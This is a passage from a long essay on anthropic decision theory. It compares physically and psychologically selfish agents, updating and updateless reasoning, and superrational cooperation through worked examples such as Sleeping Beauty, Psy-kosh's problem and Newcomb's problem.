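| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* | −*x* |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −*x* | −*x* | 0 | −*x* |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2*x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* | 1 − *x* |
| Expected utility | | 1 − 3*x*/2 | ½ − *x* | ½ − 3*x*/4 | ½ − *x* |
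| Top price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

On tails, both kinds of selfish Beauty count their own winnings and ignore Snow White's. They disagree only about the world where the coin lands heads and the machine creates Snow White. A physically selfish Beauty identifies herself with one body, which never exists in that world, so she doesn't care what happens there. A psychologically selfish Beauty identifies herself with a mind. Snow White has the same mind Beauty would have had, so Beauty counts Snow White's loss as her own.

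The psychologically selfish column matches the averaging column in every world, so by the principle about inside details, the two agents should pay the same price, 1/2. The physically selfish column does not match the summing column world by world, but the physically selfish agent's expected utility is half the summing agent's at every price. Since doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its choices, Armstrong gives these two agents the same price, 2/3.

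The factor of two matters when an agent has mixed motives. If it gives equal weight to averaging and summing, it stops buying at 3/5. If it replaces summing with physical selfishness, it stops at 4/7, because physical selfishness moves the cutoff less towards 2/3 than summing does.

The physically selfish price of 2/3 also depends on each woman being equally likely to be created on heads. If *q* is the chance that the machine picks Beauty, buying is worth ½ × *q* × (−*x*) + ½ × (1 − *x*) to her, so her top price is 1/(1 + *q*). When *q* is 1/2, Beauty and Snow White have the same top price, so neither needs to know which woman she is. When *q* is 0.9, Beauty's top price is about 0.53 and Snow White's is about 0.91, and someone who wakes without knowing which of them she is can't follow both. The psychologically selfish price is 1/2 for every *q*. Armstrong mentions a related worry that, in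 the heads world, one might want Beauty to choose behind a veil of ignorance, but he finds it unclear whether such a veil can cover not knowing that one exists.

Neither kind of selfishness is an obvious mistake. In October 2014 Armstrong defended the psychological kind by asking whether you would treat a friend differently if you learned that he was a perfect copy and that the original had never existed. He also suggested that someone who does not exist in a world might value whoever in it most resembles them. One reader asked what happens if two people resemble you equally, and why you should care about a lookalike only where you are absent. Armstrong answered that he was describing a possible set of values, not claiming that anyone should hold them. He added that people's concern for their future selves may already depend on who else exists. For example, you would probably look after a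 future self who joined a silly religion, though grudgingly. But if you had been duplicated and the other duplicate did things you approved of, you might decide that that one was your true self.

He concluded that we can't say what a selfish agent should pay until we specify its values in more detail. Ordinary selfishness is concern for a single line of future selves, each changing gradually into the next. That concept covers only worlds without copying, where both kinds of egoist behave alike. The 2017 paper goes further and suggests that we should use what an agent cares about to work out who counts as the same person, not the other way round.

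A reader objected that agreement about ordinary cases doesn't make every way of extending a concept to new cases equally good. Two early humans might agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds, then argue about the first penguin they meet, and there could still be a best answer. This is a fair objection to calling the dispute over egoism pointless, but neither the objection nor UDT settles which extension of egoism is best. An egoist who adopts UDT still has to decide how much she cares about a world that contains her double but not her.

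### The gnome in the cell

Armstrong originally argued that all selfish agents should pay 1/2, because they get the same utility as average utilitarians in any world in which they exist. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents*, a LessWrong post by the user Beluga, challenged this argument and helped bring about the distinction between the two kinds of selfishness.

Beluga's *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* begins with a benevolent creator who can program a price into the people before the coin lands. If the people share a goal, the creator can adopt it and work out the best price, which is 2/3 if they care about total welfare and 1/2 if they care about average welfare. The creator can't adopt egoists' goals, because those goals conflict.

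Beluga therefore puts a gnome in each of the two cells before the toss. On heads a human appears in one cell, and on tails a human appears in both. When a gnome sees a human, it adopts that human's goals and advises how much to pay for a ticket that pays $1 on tails. A gnome doesn't know whether its cell is the one that will stay empty on heads, so it starts with four equally likely possibilities. A human appears in three of them, and two of those three are tails. A gnome that sees a human therefore assigns tails a probability of 2/3 and advises an egoist to pay up to $2/3.

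The argument is attractive because the gnome has no self-locating puzzle to solve. It existed before the toss and would have existed whatever the result, so seeing a human is ordinary evidence about the coin. Beluga saw no reason for a selfish human to ignore the gnome's advice.

The trouble is that the same method gives the wrong price for other goals, as Beluga's post itself acknowledges. A gnome that adopts the goals of a human who sums welfare, and that knows the other gnome will give the same advice, would calculate

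⅓ × (−*x*) + ⅔ × 2(1 − *x*) = 4/3 − 5*x*/3

and recommend paying up to 4/5. For a human who averages welfare, it would recommend 2/3. The correct prices from the prior are 2/3 and 1/2.

The figure of 4/5 is arithmetically right for the question the gnome asks, but following it loses money. At a price of 75 cents, the people lose 75 cents between them on heads and gain 50 cents on tails, an average loss of 12.5 cents per toss. The gnome recommends buying because it has left out the case in which its own cell is empty and the human next door pays 75 cents for nothing. A human who sums welfare cares about that loss. If the gnome includes it, the calculation becomes

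¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × (−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

and the price returns to 2/3. The same correction brings the averaging price back to 1/2.

Beluga gives a version without uncertainty about who exists. A thousand altruists who sum welfare wait in separate rooms, and the experimenters offer the ticket to one of them on heads and to two on tails. Anyone who gets an offer should conclude that tails has a probability of 2/3. If she also doubles the tails gain because someone else is buying too, she arrives at 4/5 again. She has counted the second buyer twice, once as evidence for tails and once as an extra gain. A UDT agent avoids this by keeping the prior probability of 1/2 and doubling only the gain.

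The correction does not affect the physically selfish human, because she assigns zero utility to the world in which her cell stays empty. A commenter on Beluga's post proposed that a human should take a gnome's advice only if the gnome's utilities match hers in every possible world, including those in which she does not exist. A gnome that serves a physically selfish human meets this condition. But a gnome could instead serve whichever human is nearest. On heads, the gnome in the empty cell would then care about the human next door. Such a gnome would advise paying only 1/2, and a psychologically selfish human should listen to it.

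Let *w* be the weight that an egoist gives to the other person's loss in the world where only the other person exists. Buying at price *x* is worth ¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × (−*wx*) + ½ × (1 − *x*), so the egoist should pay at most 2/(3 + *w*). The physically selfish have a *w* of 0 and pay up to $2/3, while the psychologically selfish have a *w* of 1 and pay up to $1/2. Someone who gives partial weight to a near-duplicate should pay an amount in between. If *w* is −1, meaning the egoist would be pleased by the other person's loss, the maximum price rises to $1. In the comments, Armstrong found the same sensitivity by changing only what the gnome in the empty cell wanted. Beluga answered that a human should follow a gnome only if the gnome is indifferent to worlds without that human. For an egoist, this condition already sets *w* to 0, so the gnome's advice cannot show that *w* ought to be 0.

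### Spite as a test

Armstrong also tried to refute the 2/3 price by treating an egoist as an even mixture of two other agents. One is spiteful and values her own gain and the other person's loss equally, while the other sums everyone's welfare. When their utilities are added, the other person's welfare cancels out, leaving only concern for oneself. The summing agent pays up to 2/3. The spiteful agent should pay nothing, because she loses *x* on heads and the other person's gain cancels her own on tails. An egoist's price should therefore lie below 2/3. If the heads loss is −*x* whoever exists, buying is worth −*x*/2 to the spiteful agent and 1 − 3*x*/2 to the summing agent. The average is ½ − *x*, which gives an egoist a price of 1/2.

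The figure of 0 for spite is right on this definition, but the definition already treats the lone person on heads as the agent herself, even when that person is Snow White. If a spiteful Beauty ignores the world that contains only Snow White, buying is worth −*x*/4 to her, and she still pays nothing. Recovering an egoist then requires mixing her with a summing agent who also ignores that world and pays up to 4/5. The mixture is worth ½ − 3*x*/4, so the egoist pays up to 2/3. If a spiteful Beauty instead hates Snow White in every world, she gains from Snow White's loss on heads, so her expected gains and losses cancel and she is indifferent at any price. Mixing her with an ordinary summing agent again gives 2/3.

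Each result follows from how the spiteful agent feels about the world without her, so we can't use spite to settle the dispute between the two kinds of selfishness. In the 2017 paper, Armstrong keeps the mixture only as a description of psychological selfishness.

### Learning which person you are

Beluga later argued the other side. An egoist might pay Omega because the person who sees heads and the person who sees tails have a common past. The people whom the incubator might create have no common past, so an egoist among them might feel no closer to the person who might have been in her cell than to the person next door. Such an egoist would pay no more than 1/2. Beluga wondered whether the everyday idea of selfishness fails to settle the matter, so that an egoist could coherently pay either price.

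A commenter replied that it's strange for the egoist who pays 1/2 to change her price when she learns which cell she is in. Before she learns this, she averages over the people she might be. Afterward, she has only one possible self in each world and will pay 2/3. Yet the cell has no effect on what the ticket pays, and she would react the same way to either cell.

A psychologically selfish agent can avoid the shift, but only by coordinating with her double. Suppose Beauty and Snow White learn their names before buying, and the coupon costs 60p. By the table, Beauty gets an expected 5p if she would buy and Snow White would refuse, nothing if both would refuse, −10p if both would buy, and −15p if only Snow White would buy. Snow White's position is symmetrical. Each does better by buying, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both buy than if both refuse, which makes this a prisoner's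 dilemma. If the women reason alike and know it, they both refuse at 60p and keep to a top price of 1/2. If Beauty thinks she can choose independently, she buys, and her top price rises to 2/3.

A physically selfish Beauty has no such problem. She doesn't care what Snow White pays in any world, so she pays up to 2/3 before and after she learns her name, whether or not their decisions are linked. This makes physical selfishness the simpler choice for an egoist who wants a policy she won't regret. But if a teleporter destroys her body and builds a perfect copy elsewhere, a physically selfish agent may have to regard stepping into it as death, whereas a psychologically selfish agent would step in willingly.

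### Whether an egoist would stay selfish

In a footnote, Armstrong writes that "selfishness is not a stable concept", because agents who can change their definition of it will be motivated to do so. If he is right, an egoist who never updates might soon stop being an egoist.

The remark is convincing about agents who expect to be copied or to lose their memories. On Sunday, Beauty cares about both her wakings. If her Monday self will selfishly keep the chocolate that could have become three on Tuesday, she has a reason to change its values while she can. The egoist in Dai's copying case is in the same position. In October 2014 Armstrong listed three remedies for such an agent: adopting UDT, making commitments in advance, or valuing all its copies equally.

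But none of these remedies needs to turn the egoist into an altruist. Armstrong's paper describes a "copy-altruistic" Beauty who doesn't mind whether she or another Sleeping Beauty gets a chocolate bar, but would still rather have it herself than let Cinderella have it. Sunday Beauty has every reason to make her wakings care about each other in this way, but no comparable reason to make them care about Cinderella.

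The motive to change also depends on when the agent considers changing. The two women in the incubator have no predecessor, and the coupon gives neither kind of egoist a reason to adopt the other's values. At 60p, a physically selfish Beauty values a policy of buying at 5p. If she became psychologically selfish, she would refuse to buy and, by her present values, lose that 5p. A psychologically selfish Beauty values the same policy at −10p, so she has a reason not to become physically selfish. An extreme egoist who cared only about her present moment would have no reason to change either, because she would not care what any later self did. She would probably not live long, and Armstrong doubts that someone who values no future version of herself makes decisions at all.

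A reader of Dai's 2023 post pointed out that in an agent that updates, values without an "I" in them are unstable, as selfish values are. For example, before the coin toss, an altruist who manages a charity's money would want to pay Omega if the coin landed tails, but she will refuse once she updates on tails. UDT removes this instability for altruists and for egoists who care about a fixed person.

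Dai's complaint in that post was about values that do contain an "I". An egoist can avoid this complaint by replacing "I" with a name. But Armstrong notes that his two nationalists would no longer be identical if each belief named a country. Likewise, if Beauty's values refer to Beauty and Snow White's refer to Snow White, the two are no longer exact copies, and we need a further argument to show that their decisions are linked. A woman who wakes in the incubator with "I" in her values also can't replace it with a name until she finds out who she is.

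## The case for taking account of who you are

A woman who wakes in the incubator might learn who she is from a name on the door, and most people would expect her to use that knowledge. If she is Snow White and cares only about herself, it is hard to see why she should still consider how a plan affects Beauty. An egoist who updates can therefore reply that the argument for altruism is based on what she would have wanted before she knew who she was, but she is choosing after finding out.

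The post *in defense of anthropically updating edt* is a long defence of combining evidential decision theory with updating on evidence about who and where you are, using either SIA or SSA with a broad reference class. It doesn't argue for egoism, but an egoist can use most of the defence.

### Planning on Sunday and choosing on Monday

The usual complaint about agents who update is that someone can sell them a set of bets that loses money for certain. The post takes its example from Briggs (2010). On Sunday, Sleeping Beauty can take a bet that wins $17 if the coin lands heads and loses $14 if it lands tails. Each time she wakes, the researchers offer her another bet, which loses $19 on heads and wins $6 on tails. (Briggs leaves the margin as a small variable, set here at $1.)

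The Sunday bet is worth $1.50 on average, so she takes it. When she wakes, she follows SIA and gives heads a probability of 1/3. As an evidential decision theorist she also counts the winnings from both tails wakings:

⅓ × (−$19) + ⅔ × 2 × $6 ≈ $1.67

She takes this bet too. On heads she has won $17 and lost $19, and on tails she has lost $14 and won $12, so she is $2 poorer either way.

The author replies that it matters which choices Beauty has. If she can commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, so she sees that the two bets together lose money and commits to taking only the Sunday one. If she wakes without having committed, she believes that tails is twice as likely as heads, so the bet she is offered then is a good one whatever she did on Sunday. The philosopher Brian Hedden has defended a similar view, time-slice rationality, on which what you ought to do at a given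 time depends on your state of mind then and not on how that choice fits with your earlier or later ones.

On average she still gains $1.50 if she can commit and loses $2 if she cannot, so on Sunday she would pay up to $3.50 for a way to bind herself. The author can accept this, since people often have reason to bind a later self who will see things differently. The people in the incubator had no earlier stage like her Sunday, so nobody was ever in a position to want them bound.

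The Beauty who loses money here cares about both her wakings. An egoist who cares only about her present waking counts the $6 once, values the second bet at about −$2.33 and turns it down, so she avoids the loss. The post concludes from cases like this that the objections to updating work only against an agent who reasons evidentially and also cares about others in the same position. If these objections were reasons to change your beliefs, your probability of tails would have to depend on how selfish you were, and the author knows of no other subject where beliefs should depend on values in this way.

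That seems right about beliefs, but it doesn't determine how the agent should choose. A UDT agent can agree that, on waking, tails has a probability of 2/3 and still rank its policies using the prior probability of 1/2.

### Updating as indifference

One can also describe updating as a matter of values, in a theory that goes by the name of pseudo-Bayesian decision theory. The agent keeps its prior probabilities but assigns zero utility to every world in which it doesn't exist as a conscious observer with its present evidence. It then scores each policy *f* by

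Σ p(*w*) × m(*w*) × U(*w*,*f*), with the sum running over all worlds *w*.

Here p(*w*) is the prior probability of world *w*, U(*w*,*f*) is the value of what happens in *w* under policy *f*, and m(*w*) is 1 if the agent is in *w* with its present evidence and 0 if it isn't. An agent that updates in the ordinary way calculates the same sum, then divides it by the total prior probability of the worlds where m(*w*) is 1. Dividing every score by the same number doesn't change which policy scores highest, so the two agents choose the same policy, provided that their policy doesn't affect whether they exist.

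On this description, an agent that updates doesn't care about the worlds that its evidence rules out. This is odd for an altruist, because those worlds would also have had people in them, but it may be natural for an egoist. The physically selfish Beauty in Armstrong's coupon problem already assigns zero value to the world that contains only Snow White, so the most she would pay for the coupon would be the same if she instead updated on her own existence.

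A case with red jackets shows an egoist doing well by updating. Ten people close their eyes while someone tosses a fair coin. On heads, one of them, picked at random, gets a red jacket, and on tails all ten do. Everyone in a red jacket may then accept a deal that pays her $5 if the coin landed heads and costs her $1 if it landed tails. Beforehand, an egoist has a 1/20 chance of wearing a jacket after heads and a 1/2 chance of wearing one after tails, so a policy of accepting is worth

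1/20 × $5 − ½ × $1 = −$0.25

When she opens her eyes and sees the jacket, she raises her probability of tails to 10/11. The deal is now worth about −$0.45 to her, and she refuses it, as she would have planned to. If she had insisted that the jacket was no evidence about the coin, because somebody was bound to be wearing one, she would have valued the deal at $2 and accepted it. The post uses this case to show that people who decline to update their beliefs can also depart from the best plan, if they ignore other people's payoffs or doubt that the others will choose as they do.

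An egoist who sees the jacket can ignore the cases in which she has no jacket, because she neither wins nor loses anything in them. In counterfactual mugging, by contrast, the woman who sees tails would also have been there if the coin had landed heads, and she would have been $10,000 richer. If she is indifferent to that outcome, she cares about only one of the ways her own life could have gone, which is much narrower than ordinary selfishness.

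### Ten people and a donation

Updating can lead altruists to choose badly even when nobody is copied or drugged. *Solve Psy-kosh's non-anthropic problem* restates a puzzle by the LessWrong user Psy-kosh. Ten people who want to help the same charity sit in separate rooms while an organiser tosses a fair coin. On heads, the organiser picks one of them at random to be a "decider". On tails, nine of them are deciders. Each person learns only whether she is a decider, and each decider then says yes or no. If all the deciders say yes, the organiser donates $1,000 on tails but only $100 on heads. If they all say no, the organiser donates $700 either way. If they disagree, the organiser donates nothing.

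Before the toss, the two plans have these values:

EU(yes) = ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $550

EU(no) = ½ × $700 + ½ × $700 = $700

So they should agree to say no. But if a person then learns that she is a decider, the probability of tails rises to 0.9, because she had a 9/10 chance of being a decider on tails and a 1/10 chance on heads. If she expects the other deciders to choose as she does, saying yes appears to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910, which is more than the $700 from saying no.

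The probability of 0.9 is correct, because over many rounds nine out of ten people who hear that they are deciders hear it after tails. Yet groups that say yes will raise an average of $550 a round, and groups that say no will raise $700. The mistake is in how the altruist combines the probability with the money. Tails is so probable because it produces nine deciders, and each of the nine treats the whole $1,000 as the result of her own choice. Beluga's altruists counted a second buyer twice in the same way. If each decider counts only her share of the donation, yes is worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110 and no is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These are in the same proportion as $550 and $700.

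Including the rounds in which she isn't a decider, which are half of all rounds, gives the same answer. In those rounds the probability of heads is 0.9, so a general policy of saying yes raises an average of only 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. Averaging this with the $910 from the rounds in which she is a decider gives $550. An altruist wants the charity to have the money whether or not she is a decider, so her plan has to allow for the rounds in which others decide without her.

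*In Defense of Anthropically Updating EDT* implies that she should bind herself before the toss to saying no if she can, but that if she hasn't, saying yes is not a mistake. This is harder to accept here than in the incubator case, because all ten people existed beforehand and wanted the same thing, and they still want it after they learn their roles. An altruist who says yes therefore can't defend abandoning the plan, as an egoist could, by saying that she has found out where her interests lie.

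An egoist faces no conflict if only the deciders benefit, because learning that she is a decider doubles the value of both options and so doesn't change which is better. Suppose each decider receives the full amount and everyone else gets nothing. Before the toss, saying yes is worth $455 to her and saying no is worth $350. After she learns that she is a decider, these figures double to $910 and $700, so yes is better both times. If the deciders split the money instead, yes is worth $55 and no is worth $70 before the toss. These figures also double, so no is better both times.

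*SUDT* gives an example with higher stakes for altruists. A million people wait in separate rooms while Omega tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, Omega asks all of them to choose H or T, and on tails it asks just one of them, at random. Omega destroys the world unless everyone it asks names the side that came up. Anyone asked can be about 99.9 percent sure that the coin landed heads, because on tails each person had only a one in a million chance of being asked. If they all update, and each expects the others to choose as she does, they choose H. The world then survives with probability 1/1,000, whereas a plan to choose T would have saved it with probability 999/1,000.

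### Causal reasoning and the best policy

The $910 figure depends on treating your own answer as evidence of everyone else's. A causal decision theorist takes the other answers as fixed. If she expects the others to say no, saying yes pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, for an expected value of $10, while saying no is worth $700. If she expects them to say yes, saying yes is worth $910 and saying no is worth $70. Either plan is therefore stable once people expect it. If a group has agreed to say no, its members can update on everything they learn and still have no reason to break the agreement.

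In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer ask how often causal reasoning can arrive at the policy with the highest prior expected utility in this way. One of their examples is Newcomb's problem. A predictor shows you a clear box that holds $1,000 and a closed box, and you may take the closed box alone or both. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted you would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. A causal decision theorist normally takes both boxes, since the money is already there or it isn't. But if the predictor works by running a simulation of you, you might be the simulation. Give each possibility a probability of 1/2, and taking one box is better by

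½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

If you are the simulation, taking one box causes the predictor to fill it. Because you might be the simulation, you take one box while still reasoning causally.

Piccione and Rubinstein showed in 1997 that, when the only other choosers are exact copies of the agent, a causal decision theorist can always stably follow the best policy, provided she gives each position a probability proportional to the expected number of copies in it. This is what SIA amounts to here. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to predictors and lookalikes that match the agent only roughly, if they can be modelled as running some number of simulations of the agent and acting on the results. A more general method covers any dependence that changes smoothly with the agent's policy. If the dependence has sudden jumps, there are cases where no reasonable view about where she is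 would let a causal decision theorist stably follow the best policy.

The causal agent may also settle on some other stable policy. In one example, Dorothea and her twin Theodora each decide whether to testify against the other. Theodora reasons much as Dorothea does but more erratically, and she has to decide twice without remembering the first time. Dorothea has three stable policies. Her best policy is to stay silent with a probability of about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 on the paper's scale. Always testifying is worth about 2.08. Staying silent with a probability of about 0.36 is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy available.

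The result is also less useful to some egoists than to others. It requires the simulated Dorothea in Theodora's head to care about the real Dorothea's prison sentence, and the simulation in Newcomb's problem to want the real person to get the million. An egoist who cares only about whichever of the two she happens to be takes both boxes, because taking one gains her nothing if she is the simulation and loses her $1,000 if she is the real person.

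### When your choice is evidence that you exist

Updating gives stranger results when an agent's policy affects whether it will face the choice. In one example, Omega wakes you from a long sleep and hands you a button that only gives you a painful shock. Omega explains that either humanity is thriving and Omega predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has died out and Omega predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, Omega would have woken you without giving you a button.

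Suppose that humanity's two fates were equally likely at the start, Omega's predictions are 99 percent reliable, and you value humanity's survival at 1,000 units and avoiding the shock at 1. Under the prior, a policy of pressing the button is worth ½ × 1,000 − ½ × 1 = 499.5, because you would get the button half the time. A policy of leaving it alone is worth 500. Leaving it alone is therefore better, since humanity's fate doesn't depend on your choice.

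An evidential decision theorist who updates on having the button reasons differently. If she presses it, humanity is almost certainly thriving, and her expected utility is 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = 989. If she doesn't, humanity is almost certainly gone, and her expected utility is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. She therefore presses, even though the shock can't bring humanity back.

Treating updating as indifference doesn't help, because it only halves both figures, to 494.5 and 5. The agent now reasons that she can't affect whether humanity survives, but that she can use the button to affect which possible world contains her, and that she doesn't care about the others. Someone with those preferences ought to press. But hardly anyone has them, egoists included, because in the other worlds you still wake up and are the same person you were a moment ago. The choice of zero point is also arbitrary. If Omega values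 your world at 5 units and will create you only if it predicts that you will press, an agent that shares Omega's scale will press. Subtracting 10 from the value of every outcome ought to make no difference, but it would make the same agent prefer not to exist.

A causal decision theorist avoids the shock even if she updates. Whatever probability she gives to humanity's survival, pressing doesn't change it and leaves her 1 unit worse off. So the example, like Psy-Kosh's problem, counts against combining updating with evidential reasoning. *In Defense of Anthropically Updating EDT* admits that such results are counterintuitive but accepts them, comparing them to older puzzles for evidential decision theory. It holds that weighing an outcome makes no sense when a perfect predictor's evidence and your act together make it impossible, though you may have had reason to commit yourself earlier.

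*SUDT* gives another argument for taking account of worlds where you have no conscious existence. Omega can predict your choice by studying how you reason, without creating a conscious copy of you. Your reasoning then affects what Omega does even in a world where nobody has your experiences. You can't arrange for only the conscious versions of you to ignore the other worlds, because the conscious and unconscious versions follow the same reasoning. This should persuade anyone who cares what happens in such a world, but it gives an egoist who has nobody there to care about no reason to take account of it.

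### Whether a wish to change is a sign of irrationality

An agent that updates will often wish beforehand that it could stop its later self from updating. The main dispute is whether this makes the agent irrational. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent that has them never has a motive to change them, and they suggest using this as a test of rationality. They admit that the test is strict. Causal decision theorists, for example, fail it in Newcomb's problem because they would rather be agents who take one box.

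Demski and colleagues then prove that UDT agents pass. The proof assumes that rewards depend only on what an agent does, not on how it thinks. For every policy that involves rewriting yourself, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without rewriting, and by the assumption both have the same value. A UDT agent therefore never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues don't find this very satisfying, since the agent makes all its choices in one enormous calculation and never has to trust a later self whose decisions it can't foresee. For the more realistic UDT1, which chooses one act at a time, they need stronger assumptions. One is that the agent can judge how good its later choices will be without knowing what they are. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move is before you have found it.

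The proof works for any utility function over outcomes, including one that counts only Beauty's welfare, so it supports not updating but gives no reason to prefer altruism over egoism.

An egoist who updates fails the test, and the objection is that, by her own way of deciding, she should switch to a different one. She can reply that she should switch only from now on. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that an agent should make itself updateless with respect to the beliefs it has at the time of the change. If she does this today, she will pay Omega over any coin it tosses tomorrow. She need not pay for coins that have already landed, and she keeps what she has already learned, including who she is.

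An opponent can still treat it as a basic principle that a choice should be the best one according to some earlier prior, and the post's author concedes that nobody can prove this opponent wrong. But arguments about sure losses were supposed to support that principle, and they don't support it for someone who never occupied the earlier standpoint. An egoist who wants stable values has a reason to settle them now, but that doesn't give her a reason to adopt the values she would have had before she knew who she was.

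### Updating on some things and not others

Never updating also has drawbacks. An updateless agent that faces the biased coin in *SUDT* alone destroys the world it is in, because the same choice would have saved the world if the coin had landed tails, which was far more likely at the start. An egoist with a fixed description of herself would do the same, and would die for the sake of a life she might have led. She can defend the policy as a good bet, but it was only as good as her prior, and an agent's first beliefs may be poor. Demski and colleagues point out that an agent's earliest probabilities can be almost arbitrary if it hasn't had time to think.

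An updateless agent doesn't always have to act on those early probabilities. In a variant of counterfactual mugging that they describe, Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega lets you watch some practice tosses. On heads it will ask you for $10, and on tails it will give you $100 if you would have paid. Suppose all 98 practice tosses land heads, so that the chance of heads on the next toss is 99 percent. If Omega's prediction is about what you would do after seeing those 98 heads, a policy of paying after them is worth

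0.99 × (−$10) + 0.01 × $100 = −$8.90

and a UDT agent refuses, as it would whenever the chance of heads was above 10/11. But Omega might instead base the reward on how likely you were to pay across all the practice tosses you could have seen. In that case the UDT agent pays even after 98 heads, because its willingness to pay here also earns it money after other runs of tosses. It uses the evidence about the bias exactly when Omega does.

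An updateless egoist who learns that she is Beauty can treat that as given when she decides what to do, unless her choice as Beauty affects how she would have fared as someone else.

An agent could also update on some kinds of evidence and not others. Many such agents lie between the two extremes, and there is no simple rule for choosing among them. Omega could replace the coin with the question of whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent who expects this has a reason not to look the digit up, so that it keeps caring about both possible answers, but then it won't know the digit when it needs it. Ignorance can also be dangerous. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. A driver who commits to going straight before learning anything about the other may win, but if both do this they crash. A driver who waits to see what the other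 does can at least swerve.

An egoist could therefore update on who she is but not on how coins land. She would pay Omega, but as the chooser in Dai's copying case she would keep the 1 unit for herself.

The problems that Dai raised in *Where do selfish values come from?* made him doubt that people should be fully updateless, so he asked whether an agent might care less about worlds in which it doesn't exist without being wholly indifferent to them. If the agent gives the heads world a weight of *w*, it pays Omega $100 whenever *w* × $10,000 is more than $100, so any weight above 0.01 is enough. If the prize were only $101, the weight would have to be above 0.99. Dai also suggested that the agent's utility function, rather than its evidence, might be divided into a concern for others that never updates and a concern for itself that changes with each observation.

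An agent of this kind would say no in Psy-Kosh's problem, since the donation is for other people, and could still favour itself once it knew who it was. But it would not be reflectively consistent. Suppose a fair coin again picks Beauty or Snow White to give up 1 unit so that the other gains 3, but each now counts the other's welfare at a fifth of her own. Before either knows her role, the expected value to her of a policy of giving is 1 unit from her own welfare plus 0.2 from the other woman's. Once she learns that she is the giver, giving is worth −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, and she refuses. She would favour giving both before and after learning her role only if she counted the other woman's welfare at more than a third of her own.

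## How many other observers your policy governs

When a coin picks Beauty or Snow White to be the giver, only one of them ever has a choice. If many observers choose at once, an egoist can have two reasons to be generous. She may not know which observer she is, so she might be one of those who gain from a gift. Or others may reason as she does, so when she gives, they give too, and she receives some of what they give. These reasons support generosity towards different observers, though people often confuse them.

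### Two reasons to give

Suppose there are N observers, and each can give up c units of welfare so that the other N − 1 share B units equally. Your policy fixes the choices of m observers, including you, because they all reason exactly as you do. The rest decide in some other way. You receive the same share of whatever they give whether your policy is to give or not, so their gifts don't affect the comparison between the two policies.

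Suppose you are sure that you are one of the m. A policy of giving costs you c. The other m − 1 also give, and your share of each gift is B/(N − 1). Compared with a policy of keeping, giving is worth

(m − 1) × B/(N − 1) − c = qB − c

where q = (m − 1)/(N − 1) is the fraction of the other observers whose choices go with yours. You should give only if q is greater than c/B. If a gift costs 1 unit and brings the others 3, more than a third of them must reason as you do.

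Now suppose that you have an equal chance of being any of the N. With probability m/N you are one of those who follow the policy, and you gain qB − c. With probability (N − m)/N you are one of the rest, who pay nothing for the policy and get a share of all m gifts. Giving is then worth

(m/N) × ((m − 1)B/(N − 1) − c) + ((N − m)/N) × mB/(N − 1) = m(B − c)/N

As long as B exceeds c, this is positive for every m. When m is 1, it reduces to the earlier result for a single chooser. With 101 observers, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the two egoists value a policy of giving as follows:

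| Observers who follow your policy (m) | q | Sure of being one of the m | Equal chance of being anyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.02 |
| 21 | 0.2 | −0.4 | 0.42 |
| 51 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.01 |
| 101 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

When m is 21, a policy of giving leaves each of the 21 worse off by 0.4 units and each of the other 80 better off by 0.63. An egoist should keep her unit if she knows that she is one of the 21, but should want the 21 to give if she might be one of the 80. She therefore has reason to be altruistic towards observers who reason differently only if she thinks she might be one of them.

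The two egoists also differ over who should receive the gifts. If the 21 could give only to one another, each would gain 3 − 1 = 2 units, so the egoist who is sure of her place would now give, but only to those who reason as she does. The egoist who is unsure of her place is indifferent to whether the gifts are restricted in this way, because in both cases the 21 gifts create 42 units of net welfare and her expected share is 42/101.

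Anyone who works through this calculation is one of the m, since the m are the observers who reason this way. An egoist can assign some probability to being one of the 80 only if she sets aside how she thinks as well as what she has seen. UDT requires her to set aside only what she has seen. It is less clear that she can treat her way of reasoning as a matter of chance, since that reasoning produces the policy.

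### Hofstadter's letter

The other reason for generosity depends on how many observers choose together. Douglas Hofstadter coined the term "superrationality" in 1983 for cooperation between people who expect to reach the same decision because they reason alike. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) adapts his example. Twenty people who cannot communicate receive the same letter. Anyone who replies "C" adds $2 to the payoff of each of the other 19, and anyone who replies "D" adds $5 to their own. Each cares only about their own bank balance. According to the letter, the organiser picked them because they think similarly about odd problems like this one.

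Whatever the others do, D leaves you $5 richer than C. But if all 20 people reply D for that reason, they get $5 each, and if all reply C, they get $38 each. Hofstadter thought that if reasoning leads you to C, it will lead the others there too, because they reason as you do. He compared this to long division. A pupil who divides 507 by 13 works out the answer rather than choosing it, and can expect every other competent pupil to get the same one.

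The argument is strongest for exact copies in identical rooms, since they cannot give different replies. The link between participants' replies weakens as they become less alike, but here C can still be the better reply when the link is much weaker. Replying C costs you $5 and each extra C from someone else brings you $2, so you gain if your replying C means that at least three more of the other 19 do too.

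Links can also be partial. Oesterheld considers two agents who can each provide the other with a benefit B by giving up c. Let d be the probability that the other gives if you give, minus the probability that the other gives if you don't. Giving is then worth dB − c. If there is an 80 percent chance that the other will do whatever you do, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so giving is worthwhile only if B is more than 5/3 of c. In the example with N observers, the average of d over all the others replaces q.

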